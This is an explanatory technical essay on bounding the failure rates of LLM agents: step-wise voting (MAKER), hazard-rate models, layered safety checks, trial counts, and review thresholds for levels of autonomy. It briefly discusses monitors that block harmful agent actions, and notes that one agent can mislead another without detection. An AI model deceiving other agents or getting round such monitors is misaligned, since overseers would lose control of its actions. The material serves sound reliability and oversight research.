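*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a system can get by correcting errors at every step. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

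MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. Each call receives the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which the system passes to the next call. No call receives the full history, so the prompt doesn't grow as the task goes on.

Several calls work on the same move, and the system accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. If each call is independently right with probability p, and all the wrong calls give the same answer, the right answer wins with probability

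pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The worst case is when all the wrong calls give the same answer, because wrong votes do less harm when they are split. The table shows the formula's results for the whole puzzle.

| Votes ahead (k) | Success if 0.1% of calls are wrong | Success if 1% of calls are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 35% | 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 98.9% |

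With GPT-4.1 mini and k = 3, MAKER made every move correctly. It also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them and the badly formatted ones left fewer moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, and such moves are the main threat to voting. Some moves were still harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

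At three votes per move, the puzzle takes more than three million model calls. The required lead k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost rises only slightly faster than the number of steps. But the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps assigned to each call, because two votes match only if the whole sequence matches. At p = 0.99, assigning 100 steps to each call would multiply the cost by about 2.7, and assigning 1,000 would multiply it by about 23,000. Meyerson and colleagues found that o3-mini made the fewest errors per step, but GPT-4.1 mini would complete the puzzle for thousands of dollars less.

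The Towers of Hanoi is almost ideal for this method. The strategy is known and can go in every prompt, and a short description of the disks contains everything else a call needs. Each step has exactly one right move, so the system can compare votes by exact match. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, and the researchers could measure it in advance because they knew every right answer. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether language models can carry out a very long procedure. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an article by the company behind MAKER, describes the result as flawless execution of a known plan and leaves planning for later work.

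In a library upgrade, by contrast, two correct rewrites of the same function will rarely match exactly, and the agent finds out some of the steps only as it works. Voting also fails if the model is more likely to be wrong than right. If p is 40% on one move, the right answer wins 23% of the time with k = 3, and less often with a larger k.

MAKER also cannot repair a move once the wrong answer has won the vote, because every later call treats the position it receives as correct. *LEAD* (2026) calls this a "no-recovery bottleneck" and finds that it matters in practice because errors concentrate on a few hard steps. An average error rate measured on a sample of steps could easily miss those steps.

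### Does the failure rate stay constant during a task?

It is often unclear what counts as one step of a real task, so METR measures a task's length by how long a person needs to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon, T₅₀, is the length at which its predicted success rate is 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute of human working time. Statisticians call this rate the hazard. If it is constant, success falls with length t as

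success rate = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

This is the continuous version of qⁿ, so doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about a third of T₅₀, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. The model fitted METR's data fairly well, which Ord saw as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

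Some of the same data did not fit so well. METR found 80% horizons that were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, rather than three. People's success also declined much more slowly than the model predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of those that took 12. At a constant hazard, the second figure would be 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, which halves the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it.)

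In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which can be written as

success rate = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^κ)

The hazard is constant if κ (kappa) is 1, falls during the task if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton estimated κ at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table applies this to an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

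| Length of task | Success at a constant hazard | Success with κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.9% | 94.2% |
| 6 minutes | 93.3% | 84.0% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6.3% | 20.3% |

The Weibull curve predicts a higher success rate on long tasks but a lower one on short tasks, and the short tasks matter more to anyone who needs high reliability. METR's curve fits the data slightly better still, and its 99% horizon is 20 times longer than the Weibull curve's. Ord concludes that nobody really knows these 99% horizons.

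It is also doubtful that the hazard falls during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve drawn through many different tasks cannot establish this. Suppose each task has a constant hazard, with a half-life of 30 minutes for half the tasks and four hours for the other half. Average success would be 55% on one-hour tasks and 38% on two-hour tasks. If all tasks shared the same constant hazard, success on two-hour tasks would be 55% squared, or 30%. The hazard seems to fall only because the average mixes easy and hard tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

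Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations because they show how much tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao used METR's repeated runs this way and found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. For several leading models, it seemed to rise. But in the newer of METR's two data releases, the apparent rise disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks whose length was measured by timing people, so it is far from certain.

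Zhao's analysis also has to assume that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. To test this kind of assumption, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic where each calculation uses the previous result. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a chain of 48. With another open model, gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the chain had 96 steps than when it had 48. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

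These are arithmetic exercises rather than agent tasks, but they suggest that q measured on short tasks may be too high for long ones. They also support splitting up long tasks. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate problem, starting from the correct result of step 24, its error rate fell back to about that of a short chain. An agent would need a reliable check after step 24 to know that its starting value was correct.

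### Adding up failures that are not independent

When steps are not independent, the product qⁿ can be wrong in either direction. The union bound holds regardless:

P(at least one step fails) ≤ sum of the steps' failure probabilities

In the example with a gate at every step, each step fails 0.106% of the time, so at most 10.6% of upgrades contain an error. This guarantees a success rate of at least 89.4%, close to the 89.9% for independent errors. Without gates, the bound is 100 × 1% = 100%, which guarantees nothing. The union bound is therefore useful only if the rates are small. The rates must also be those within the full task, where a step may fail more often than when tested alone.

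Dependence between steps often makes the true success rate higher than the bound. If errors cluster in a few bad runs, more runs have no errors. But clustering is harmful when several checks test the same piece of work, as in the previous section.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a way to combine the failure rates of different checks. Each layer of checks has a contract, which states what the layer assumes about its input and what it guarantees, with some probability, if the assumption holds. Their example is a care-home robot that has to visit three residents, bring water if needed and let people rest:

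- The user layer (U) checks the plan against the instruction, the robot's permissions and the home's policies before anything happens.
- The operational layer (O) checks current conditions. If a medical procedure is under way in one of the rooms, it blocks that visit.
- The functional layer (F) controls movement. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm.

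Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. The operational layer can assume, for example, that the plan includes only rooms the robot may enter. By the chain rule of probability,

P(safe) = P(U holds) × P(O holds, given U) × P(F holds, given U and O)

With the illustrative values that Bensalem and colleagues choose, the chain rule gives a success rate of 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 85.7%. The rule is exact and doesn't require independence, but it does require measuring each layer's performance on what the previous layers let through. If only the layers' overall failure rates are known, here 5%, 10% and 8%, the union bound guarantees a success rate of at least 77%. Treating the layers as independent would give 78.7%. The chain-rule figure is higher because the example assumes that removing bad plans makes the later layers' work easier, which may not be true of a real system.

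Strong layers cannot make up for a weak one. If the operational layer's success rate fell from 90% to 75%, the union bound would guarantee an overall success rate of only 62%. Raising both of the other layers to 99% would increase that guarantee to only 73%.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that a safe agent needs at least three layers because the information it needs arrives at three times: before the robot observes anything, once it has sensed its surroundings, and while it moves. That argument fits robots better than coding agents, but the chain rule applies to any number of stages. In the library upgrade, a plan gate could guarantee that the plan covers every file that uses the library, and the step checks would rely on that guarantee. If the plan misses a file, every step can pass its check and the program will still be broken.

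Bensalem and colleagues describe their bounds as a target for certification, not something a team could use to certify an agent today. They list several missing pieces:

- Each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones, so standard methods for estimating failure rates from independent samples don't apply. An error of four percentage points in the operational layer's rate would change the 85.7% by almost as much.
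- Every estimated rate has a margin of error. The combined margin grows with each layer, and nobody has a good method for calculating it.
- If several layers use the same language model, one weakness can make them all fail together. The union bound remains valid but may be too pessimistic to approve a system that is in fact safe enough.
- A conventional contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails, even slightly. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer guarantees that weaken gradually, but this requires a way to measure how far a plan's meaning is from what the contract assumed.
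- The layers don't check messages between agents, so one agent can mislead another without any single message being clearly malicious.

The bounds also cover safety alone, and a layer that blocked every action would satisfy them.

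## What a failure-rate bound says and how much testing it takes

An agent has an average failure rate over a kind of task and a failure rate on each individual task. If it attempted the same library upgrade a thousand times, starting afresh each time, it might fail 3 times or 300. The bound P(failure rate > r) < ε can therefore refer to either rate, and an agent can satisfy one version of the bound without satisfying the other.

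### Two readings of the bound

On the average reading, ε limits the doubt about whether the agent's average failure rate exceeds r, and more testing reduces that doubt. On the per-task reading, ε limits the share of tasks on which the agent fails more often than r. More testing gives a more precise estimate of that share, but reducing it requires a better agent or an easier range of tasks.

The table compares two hypothetical agents, with r at 1% and ε at 5%. It assumes enough testing to know their rates with certainty.

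| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Where it fails | 5% of the time on one task in ten, never on the others | Every time on one task in fifty, never on the others |
| Average failure rate | 0.5% | 2% |
| Bound on the average reading | Holds | Does not hold |
| Share of tasks with a failure rate above 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Bound on the per-task reading | Does not hold | Holds |

A team that does a thousand different upgrades once each should prefer agent A, which will get about 5 wrong, to agent B, which will get about 20 wrong. A company that wants to run one particular job every night might prefer agent B, because there is a 98% chance that B never fails on that job, but a 10% chance that A fails on it about once every three weeks.

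Whether a real agent succeeds depends partly on the task and partly on chance. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a low-cost model succeeded in 29.6% of its runs on airline customer-service tasks, but in all five runs on only 8.0% of the tasks. The second figure would have been about 0.2% if every task had been equally hard, and 29.6% if each task had always turned out the same way. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between runs, differences between tasks, and uncertainty in the estimate, which a single success rate combines.

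Most methods bound the average failure rate across tasks. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether a company can deploy an agent, and states that a pass applies to the whole system over its kind of work, not to any individual task. The trial counts below also concern the average, except those given for single tasks.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose an agent's true failure rate is exactly r and its trials are independent. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. If this probability is at most ε, a clean record would be surprising for such an agent, and even more so for a worse one. Solving (1 − r)ⁿ ≤ ε for n gives

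n ≥ ln ε / ln(1 − r)

When failures do occur, the calculation uses the probability of seeing that many failures or fewer. The table gives the number of trials each limit requires.

| Limit r | No failures (ε = 5%) | One failure (ε = 5%) | Two failures (ε = 5%) | No failures (ε = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 4,603 |

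Making the limit ten times lower requires about ten times as many trials, but cutting ε from 5% to 1% requires only about 1.5 times as many. For a bound on the residual failure rate, only accepted work counts as a trial. If the tests accept 69% of attempts, as in the background example, getting 299 trials takes about 430 attempts.

Small samples support only loose bounds. Lin and colleagues found 7 failures in 34 repaired repositories. With ε at 5%, this gives an upper bound of about 35% on the failure rate.

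In this frequentist form of the bound, ε describes the test rather than the agent. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which applies the same formula to self-driving cars, explains that a limit calculated from data either covers the true rate or doesn't. The 5% means that if many agents with failure rates just above 1% took the 299-trial test, about 5% of them would pass. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proves a bound of this form for an LLM judge that decides only the cases where its confidence is high enough. Whatever the judge's true failure rate on those cases, the calculated upper limit falls below it in at most a fraction δ of calibration samples, where δ corresponds to ε.

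The guarantee holds only if the team fixes its plan before it sees the results. Suppose a team plans 299 trials, gets one failure and continues to 473 because the table allows one failure in 473 trials. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% then has two chances to pass, and it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the team instead changes a prompt after each failed test and restarts the 299 trials, and the changes leave the failure rate at 1%, the agent has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests. Retrying until a fallible verifier accepts creates the same problem. To prevent this, Chatrath and colleagues have the team choose all its settings on one set of cases, freeze them, and run the test on cases it has not used. If the system fails, any changed version needs a new set.

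A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes a 299-trial test only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% passes only 74% of the time. A 628-trial test that allows up to two failures would pass the 0.1% agent 97% of the time, with the same 5% risk of passing an agent at the limit.

The per-task reading needs much more evidence. One way to get it is to bound the average failure rate, because the share of tasks with a failure rate above r can't exceed the average divided by r. To show that fewer than 5% of tasks have a failure rate above 1%, a team can test 5,990 different tasks without a failure, which shows that the average is below 0.05%. A team with few tasks could instead run 62 of them 299 times each without a failure, for a total of 18,538 runs.

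### The Bayesian form and its prior

The Bayesian form gives what the formula seems to promise, a probability that this agent's failure rate exceeds r. In exchange it needs a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the team believed about the rate before testing. A common choice is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), because the update is simple. After n trials with k failures, the new distribution, called the posterior, is

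Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

Under the Beta(1, 1) prior, all failure rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely. After 299 trials without a failure, the posterior is Beta(1, 300), which has a mean of 0.33%. The probability that the failure rate exceeds 1% is then 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. After 473 trials with one failure, the posterior is Beta(2, 473), and the probability that the rate exceeds 1% is also 4.9%. With this prior, the two forms of the bound nearly agree.

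Other priors give very different answers from the same data. A Beta prior works like a record of earlier trials, as the table shows.

| Prior | Equivalent to starting from Beta(1, 1) and seeing | Chance that the rate exceeds 1%, before testing | The same after 299 trials with no failures | Trials with no failures needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | Nothing | 99% | 4.9% | 298 |
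| Beta(1, 99) | 98 trials, no failures | 37% | 1.8% | 200 |
| Beta(10, 90) | 98 trials, 9 failures | Over 99.9% | 99% | About 1,470 |

The optimistic prior reduces the testing needed by about a hundred trials. This is reasonable if the team already has evidence equivalent to a hundred trials without a failure, for example from a very similar agent on the same kind of task. If the prior is only a guess, the bound depends partly on that guess.

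With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the posterior also gives an agent that has completed 299 upgrades without a failure about an even chance of completing the next 299 without one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derive the same result for running time in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If an observer starts with no relevant knowledge, a program that has run for t hours without failing has a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours without failing.

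A Beta curve can also describe how failure rates differ from task to task. This curve can look identical to the posterior for the average failure rate, but more trials narrow only the posterior.

### Do the trials represent the agent's real work?

The trial counts assume that the test tasks are a random sample of the work the agent will get. Suppose an agent fails on 0.2% of simple upgrades and 5% of hard ones. If one test task in ten is hard, its failure rate in the test is 0.68%, and a 1% limit is correct. But if four in ten of a team's upgrades are hard, the agent's failure rate on that team's upgrades is 2.1%, and running more trials on the original mix of tasks won't reveal it.

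Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system's reliability varies greatly between sites. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes the same point in its title. Reliability engineers call a user's mix of work the operational profile, and *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as no less fundamental for language models than for other software. A team that knows its own mix can test simple and hard upgrades separately and weight the results accordingly.

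Test cases written to cover particular rules don't form such a sample. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, generate scenarios from the regulations that apply to an industry. This is a good way to find faults. At a Vietnamese bank, they used simulation to trace two missed matches against a sanctions list to a setting that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. But the share of generated scenarios that an agent fails isn't its failure rate at the bank, because the scenarios weren't drawn from the bank's customers.

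### Repeated runs of the same task

Running each of 60 tasks five times produces 300 results, but not 300 independent trials. If an agent succeeds on a task once, it will probably succeed on the same task again. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures this with the intraclass correlation ρ (rho), the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. With m runs per task,

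effective number of trials = total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

which has the same form as Kohli's formula for correlated judges. A pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in simulated workplaces, found a correlation of 0.48. At that value, the 300 runs are worth about 103 independent trials. If none of them failed, the limit would be about 2.9% instead of 1%, and no number of extra runs on the same 60 tasks could be worth more than 125 trials.

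When failures are rare, the formula is only a guide, because you can't estimate how strongly failures cluster from a test without any. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that language models' failures were concentrated on a small subset of inputs. In the extreme case, an agent always fails on a few tasks and never on the others. Only the number of different tasks then matters, so 60 tasks without a failure support an upper limit of 4.9% on the failure rate.

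It is safer to treat the task as the unit of analysis, as several recent evaluations do. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran 15 tasks five times each and reports that treating every run as independent would typically have made the margins of error about 1.5 times too narrow. Chatrath and colleagues apply the same rule to cases that share a patient, customer or site, and it would also apply to 300 upgrades from ten repositories.

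Published results are often hard to interpret because they count different things as trials or omit the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero failure rates reported by AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Some other reports gave a rate of 0% without the number of trials, which is needed to calculate a bound.

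### Wrong labels and later changes

The verifier that accepts upgrades can't also decide whether each trial failed. If its tests label the upgrades too, all 299 accepted upgrades will count as correct, and the calculation will give a limit of 1% however bad the agent is.

An independent reviewer can also miss failures. If the reviewer catches 80% of them, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% appears to fail 0.8% of the time, so the test needs 373 clean trials instead of 299. This correction requires a good estimate of the reviewer's catch rate. It doesn't help if there is a whole class of failures the reviewer can't see, such as faults that appear only under heavy use.

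Errors in labels are hard to avoid with language models. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* points out that anyone can see the result of a coin toss, but rules, people or other models have to judge an LLM's work, and they may disagree or share a bias. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) labeled generated code using the hidden tests of LeetCode, a programming exercise website. It acknowledges that these tests can accept wrong programs and that the study had no better tests to measure how often they do.

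A bound also applies only to the agent that was tested, so Bensalem and colleagues would estimate every probability again after a change of model. Old results still have some value, but using them requires a judgement about how much the change matters. Suppose a team's tests left a 4.9% chance that the failure rate was above 1%, and the team then judges there is a 10% chance that an update has pushed the rate above that limit. The overall chance that the rate is above 1% is now about 14%. A provider may also change how it runs a model without the team noticing, so the team needs to repeat some tests even when it has changed nothing itself.

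### Tasks made of dependent steps

When the steps of a task depend on each other, the simplest solution is to treat the whole task as one trial. If each task is an upgrade, for example, its steps may then depend on each other in any way, as long as the upgrades are independent.

Testing the steps separately rarely reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose we want to use the union bound to show, with 95% confidence, that an upgrade with 100 different steps fails less than 1% of the time. If we divide both the 1% limit and the 5% doubt equally among the steps, we must show with 99.95% confidence that each step fails less than 0.01% of the time. That takes about 76,000 trials per step without a failure, or 7.6 million in all. Analysing the trials of all the steps together reduces this to about 300 per step, which is as much work as running 300 whole upgrades.

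Step tests are more useful for events that require every step in a series to succeed, such as an agent completing a dangerous task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests that divide such a task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. In a published test of two early Gemini models, each model failed all ten runs at each of the task's four milestones.

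Even with those 40 failures, the chance of success at each milestone could be as high as 8.8% (with ε at 2.5%). Four successes in a row would then have a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. The risk over many attempts depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the evidence shows that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one. If the agent keeps its progress, the same evidence shows this for only 10 attempts.

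This method doesn't require independent steps. The agent may remember earlier attempts and change its approach, but its chance of passing a milestone must never rise above the chance in the prepared test, whatever has happened before. Suppose the agent has some key piece of knowledge in 5% of campaigns and passes every milestone in those, but passes none in the rest. Testing would give a 5% chance at each milestone, and multiplying would give 0.25% for a task with two milestones. The true figure is 5%, and the test can't detect the discrepancy. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite evidence that estimates from milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

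Bensalem and colleagues list other statistical tools that tolerate some dependence. Martingale bounds allow each result to depend on earlier ones. Anytime-valid methods give limits that stay correct however often a team looks at the data, so the team could also extend a test after a failure, but the limits are wider. Nobody has yet adapted these tools to agents whose runs vary in length and pass through several different kinds of check.

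### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

Some uses require failure rates far below 0.1%. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that airliners have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. By their 50:50 rule, an observer with no prior knowledge would have to watch a system run for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, without a failure to give it even odds of running another billion without one. Strong prior beliefs would shorten the test, but in one of their examples the observer must already more or less believe what the test was meant to show.

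Butler and Finelli (1993) reach a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a flight system is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, its average time to failure at that limit is 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because testing finds the common faults first and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini show data from one command-and-control system in which total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out takes another long test.

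The American death rate from driving is 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that self-driving cars do no worse on those measures.

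An agent that upgrades libraries is easier to test than an aircraft. It is closer to an exception that Butler and Finelli mention, a system that receives few inputs and can process each one much faster than they arrive. If a system gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could support even their very low failure rate. But they add that somebody must also check whether each answer is right, and for agents this is usually the slow part. If an expert needs an hour to review each upgrade, a limit of 1% takes about seven and a half weeks of full-time work, 0.1% takes a year and a half, and one in 100,000 takes about 150 years.

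Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, look back at the debate and deny that they had set a fixed numerical limit. What a test can show depends on the system and the budget. Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt is then whether the simulation, and the way its results are classed as correct or incorrect, can be trusted.

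### Ways to claim more than testing shows

One answer is to design the system so that no single part needs an extremely low failure rate. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design that leads to a very simple formula. It pairs a complex main system with a second one so simple that it may have no faults at all. The pair fails only if the main system fails and the simple one is faulty, so

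chance of failure ≤ failure rate of the main system × chance that the simple system has a fault

If an agent tries to change a live database without a backup in 1% of its runs, and there is a 5% chance that the monitor meant to block this has any fault, the chance that a run makes such a change is at most 0.05% (1% × 5%). Testing could establish the 1%, but the 5% has to come from inspecting the monitor or proving it correct. The calculation also assumes that the uncertainties about the two numbers are independent, and it covers only the harm that the monitor is built to prevent.

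Combining two complex systems reduces failures less than it would if they failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini report that programs written by separate teams fail together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. LLM judges also make correlated errors.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the team states only the prior beliefs it can defend, and the calculation uses the worst prior that fits them. Suppose a team is 90% confident, from earlier evidence, that an agent's failure rate is at most 0.1%, and has no other belief about it. The worst prior puts the remaining 10% of the probability just above the 1% limit, where a bad agent is hardest to detect. In that case, 83 independent trials without a failure are enough to bring the probability of a rate above 1% below 5%. If the team is instead 90% confident only that the rate is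 at most 1%, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability at the limit and 10% just above it. These rates are too close for any number of failure-free trials to distinguish, so the probability of a rate above 1% stays at 10%.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the method to trials that may not be independent. They find that a team needs a certain level of confidence before it begins, or even favourable results will eventually lower that confidence. In some cases, a record without failures supports a weaker claim than one with a few failures. One possible explanation is that a perfect record could mean the trials were nearly identical, while mixed results suggest they tested different things. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring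 even slight correlations can, in the worst case, make a claim dangerously optimistic.

A good track record provides a weaker prior than people expect. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has met its target in all n earlier projects. If we start with no knowledge of the method's success rate, the chance that it meets the target again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, which is too low to support a claim with ε at 5%. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones.

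Operation can provide far more trials than any test, and those trials come from the work the agent actually does. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems could start under less strict requirements, as long as people openly treat this as a decision about acceptable risk. A team could let an agent upgrade a few unimportant programs first and count each upgrade as a trial. Labelling the results is again difficult, because operation reveals only the failures that somebody notices, and some appear months later. A model update in the meantime also makes the older results less relevant.

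A proof removes the need to count trials, at least for the property it covers. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini objected to relying on proof because it can contain errors and applies to a formal description rather than to the system in the real world. By 2011 they thought the tools had improved, but complained that nobody collected data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. They also distinguish evidence that a program is perfect from evidence that its failure rate is below some number. A proof is the first kind of evidence, so it enters the calculation as a probability that the program is perfect, as with the simple monitor.

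Even with a sound verifier, a team needs to know how often accepted work isn't what the user wanted. Only a sample of real tasks can establish that rate, and it again takes 299 tasks without a failure to bound the rate at 1%.

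## From a failure-rate bound to a level of autonomy

Whether a person should review an agent's work depends on the failure rate, but also on what a failure costs, what a review costs and how many failures the reviewer would notice. Reviewing each accepted result pays when

residual failure rate × share of failures the reviewer catches × loss per failure > cost of a review

Suppose it costs $20 to review a library upgrade and $2,000 to deal with a broken one after it goes live, and the reviewer catches 80% of the broken ones. Review then saves money if the residual failure rate is above 20 / (0.8 × 2,000), or 1.25%. In the background example, 8.7% of the accepted upgrades were wrong, so each review would prevent $139 in losses on average. For the agent behind strict tests, which has a rate of 1.6%, a review prevents about $26 in losses and is barely worth its cost. At a rate of 0.5%, it prevents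 only $8 in losses, which is less than the $20 it costs.

The loss in the formula should include only what a review avoids. If someone still has to spend $300 repairing a broken upgrade after the reviewer catches it, the loss is $1,700 and the threshold rises to about 1.5%. Reviewers also reject some good upgrades, which adds to the cost of reviewing.

The rule works best when applied separately to groups of results that differ in risk. In the earlier example of a team with easy and hard upgrades, about 28% of the upgrades that passed on the fifth attempt were wrong. Reviewing one of these saves $448, so the team should keep reviewing them even if its average failure rate is low enough to stop reviewing the rest.

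The rule compares average costs, so it strictly requires the expected failure rate rather than an upper bound. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, 79 trials without a failure bring the expected rate below 1.25%, whereas an upper bound of 1.25% with ε at 5% requires 239 such trials. The bound is still the safer basis for deciding to stop reviewing, because the figure of 79 depends heavily on the prior, and a team that has stopped looking at the results may take a long time to find out that it was wrong.

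### Reversible mistakes and rare catastrophes

The threshold depends heavily on the size of the loss. The table uses invented losses and keeps the $20 review cost and the 80% catch rate.

| Failure | Loss | Review pays above |
|---|---|---|
| A broken upgrade that the team notices and undoes within minutes | $100 | 25% |
| A broken upgrade that reaches customers | $2,000 | 1.25% |
| Damaged records in the live database | $50,000 | 0.05% |
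| Permanent loss of the customer database | $10 million | 0.00025% |

Being able to undo a change easily limits the damage from a failure only if somebody notices the failure in time. An upgrade that silently drops duplicate records may run for months, and restoring last week's version of the code won't bring the records back. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) asks how quickly a team would learn that an agent is wrong, how cleanly it could undo the work, and what would prove the work right. By these criteria, rewriting a payment system with strong tests and a clean way to undo the changes can justify more autonomy than automating documentation that nobody can check against a reliable source.

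A single failure rate can't cover both the last row of the table and the others. Suppose 1% of an agent's upgrades break something worth $2,000, and one in 10,000 destroys the customer database. The ordinary failures cost an average of $20 per upgrade. The database losses cost an average of $1,000 per upgrade but add almost nothing to the failure rate, and a test of 299 upgrades would have only a 3% chance of including one. Averages are also a poor guide to a loss that would bankrupt the company, because a bankrupt company can't benefit from the savings on other upgrades.

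The catastrophe therefore needs its own bound, which is one in 400,000 by the cost rule. Showing that by testing alone would take about 1.2 million trials without a catastrophe. A team will do better to make the catastrophe impossible or to block it separately. It can deny the agent access to the live database, or put a simple monitor in front of the database and use the product rule from the previous section.

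### Five levels, defined by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Its five levels follow from what the user does:

- At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and directs the work while the agent helps on request.
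- At level 2 the user is a collaborator. Both can plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
- At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and acts over long periods but asks for advice and preferences, and the user can request changes but not make them directly.
- At level 4 the user is an approver, who steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to take a consequential action.
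- At level 5 the user is an observer, with a log to read and an emergency off switch.

The essay doesn't assign failure rates to these levels, so the rates in the next table are only illustrative. Here r is the limit on the share of accepted upgrades that are wrong, counted before any human review.

| Level | The user's part in a library upgrade | r | ε | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
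| 1, operator | Decides which calls to change and checks every edit | No bound | No bound | None |
| 2, collaborator | Rewrites some files and reads the agent's work on the others | 20% | 20% | 8 |
| 3, consultant | Comments on the plan and answers questions about unclear cases | 5% | 10% | 45 |
| 4, approver | Approves changes to the live database, but not ordinary merges | 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 5, observer | Reads the log | 0.1% | 1% | 4,603 |

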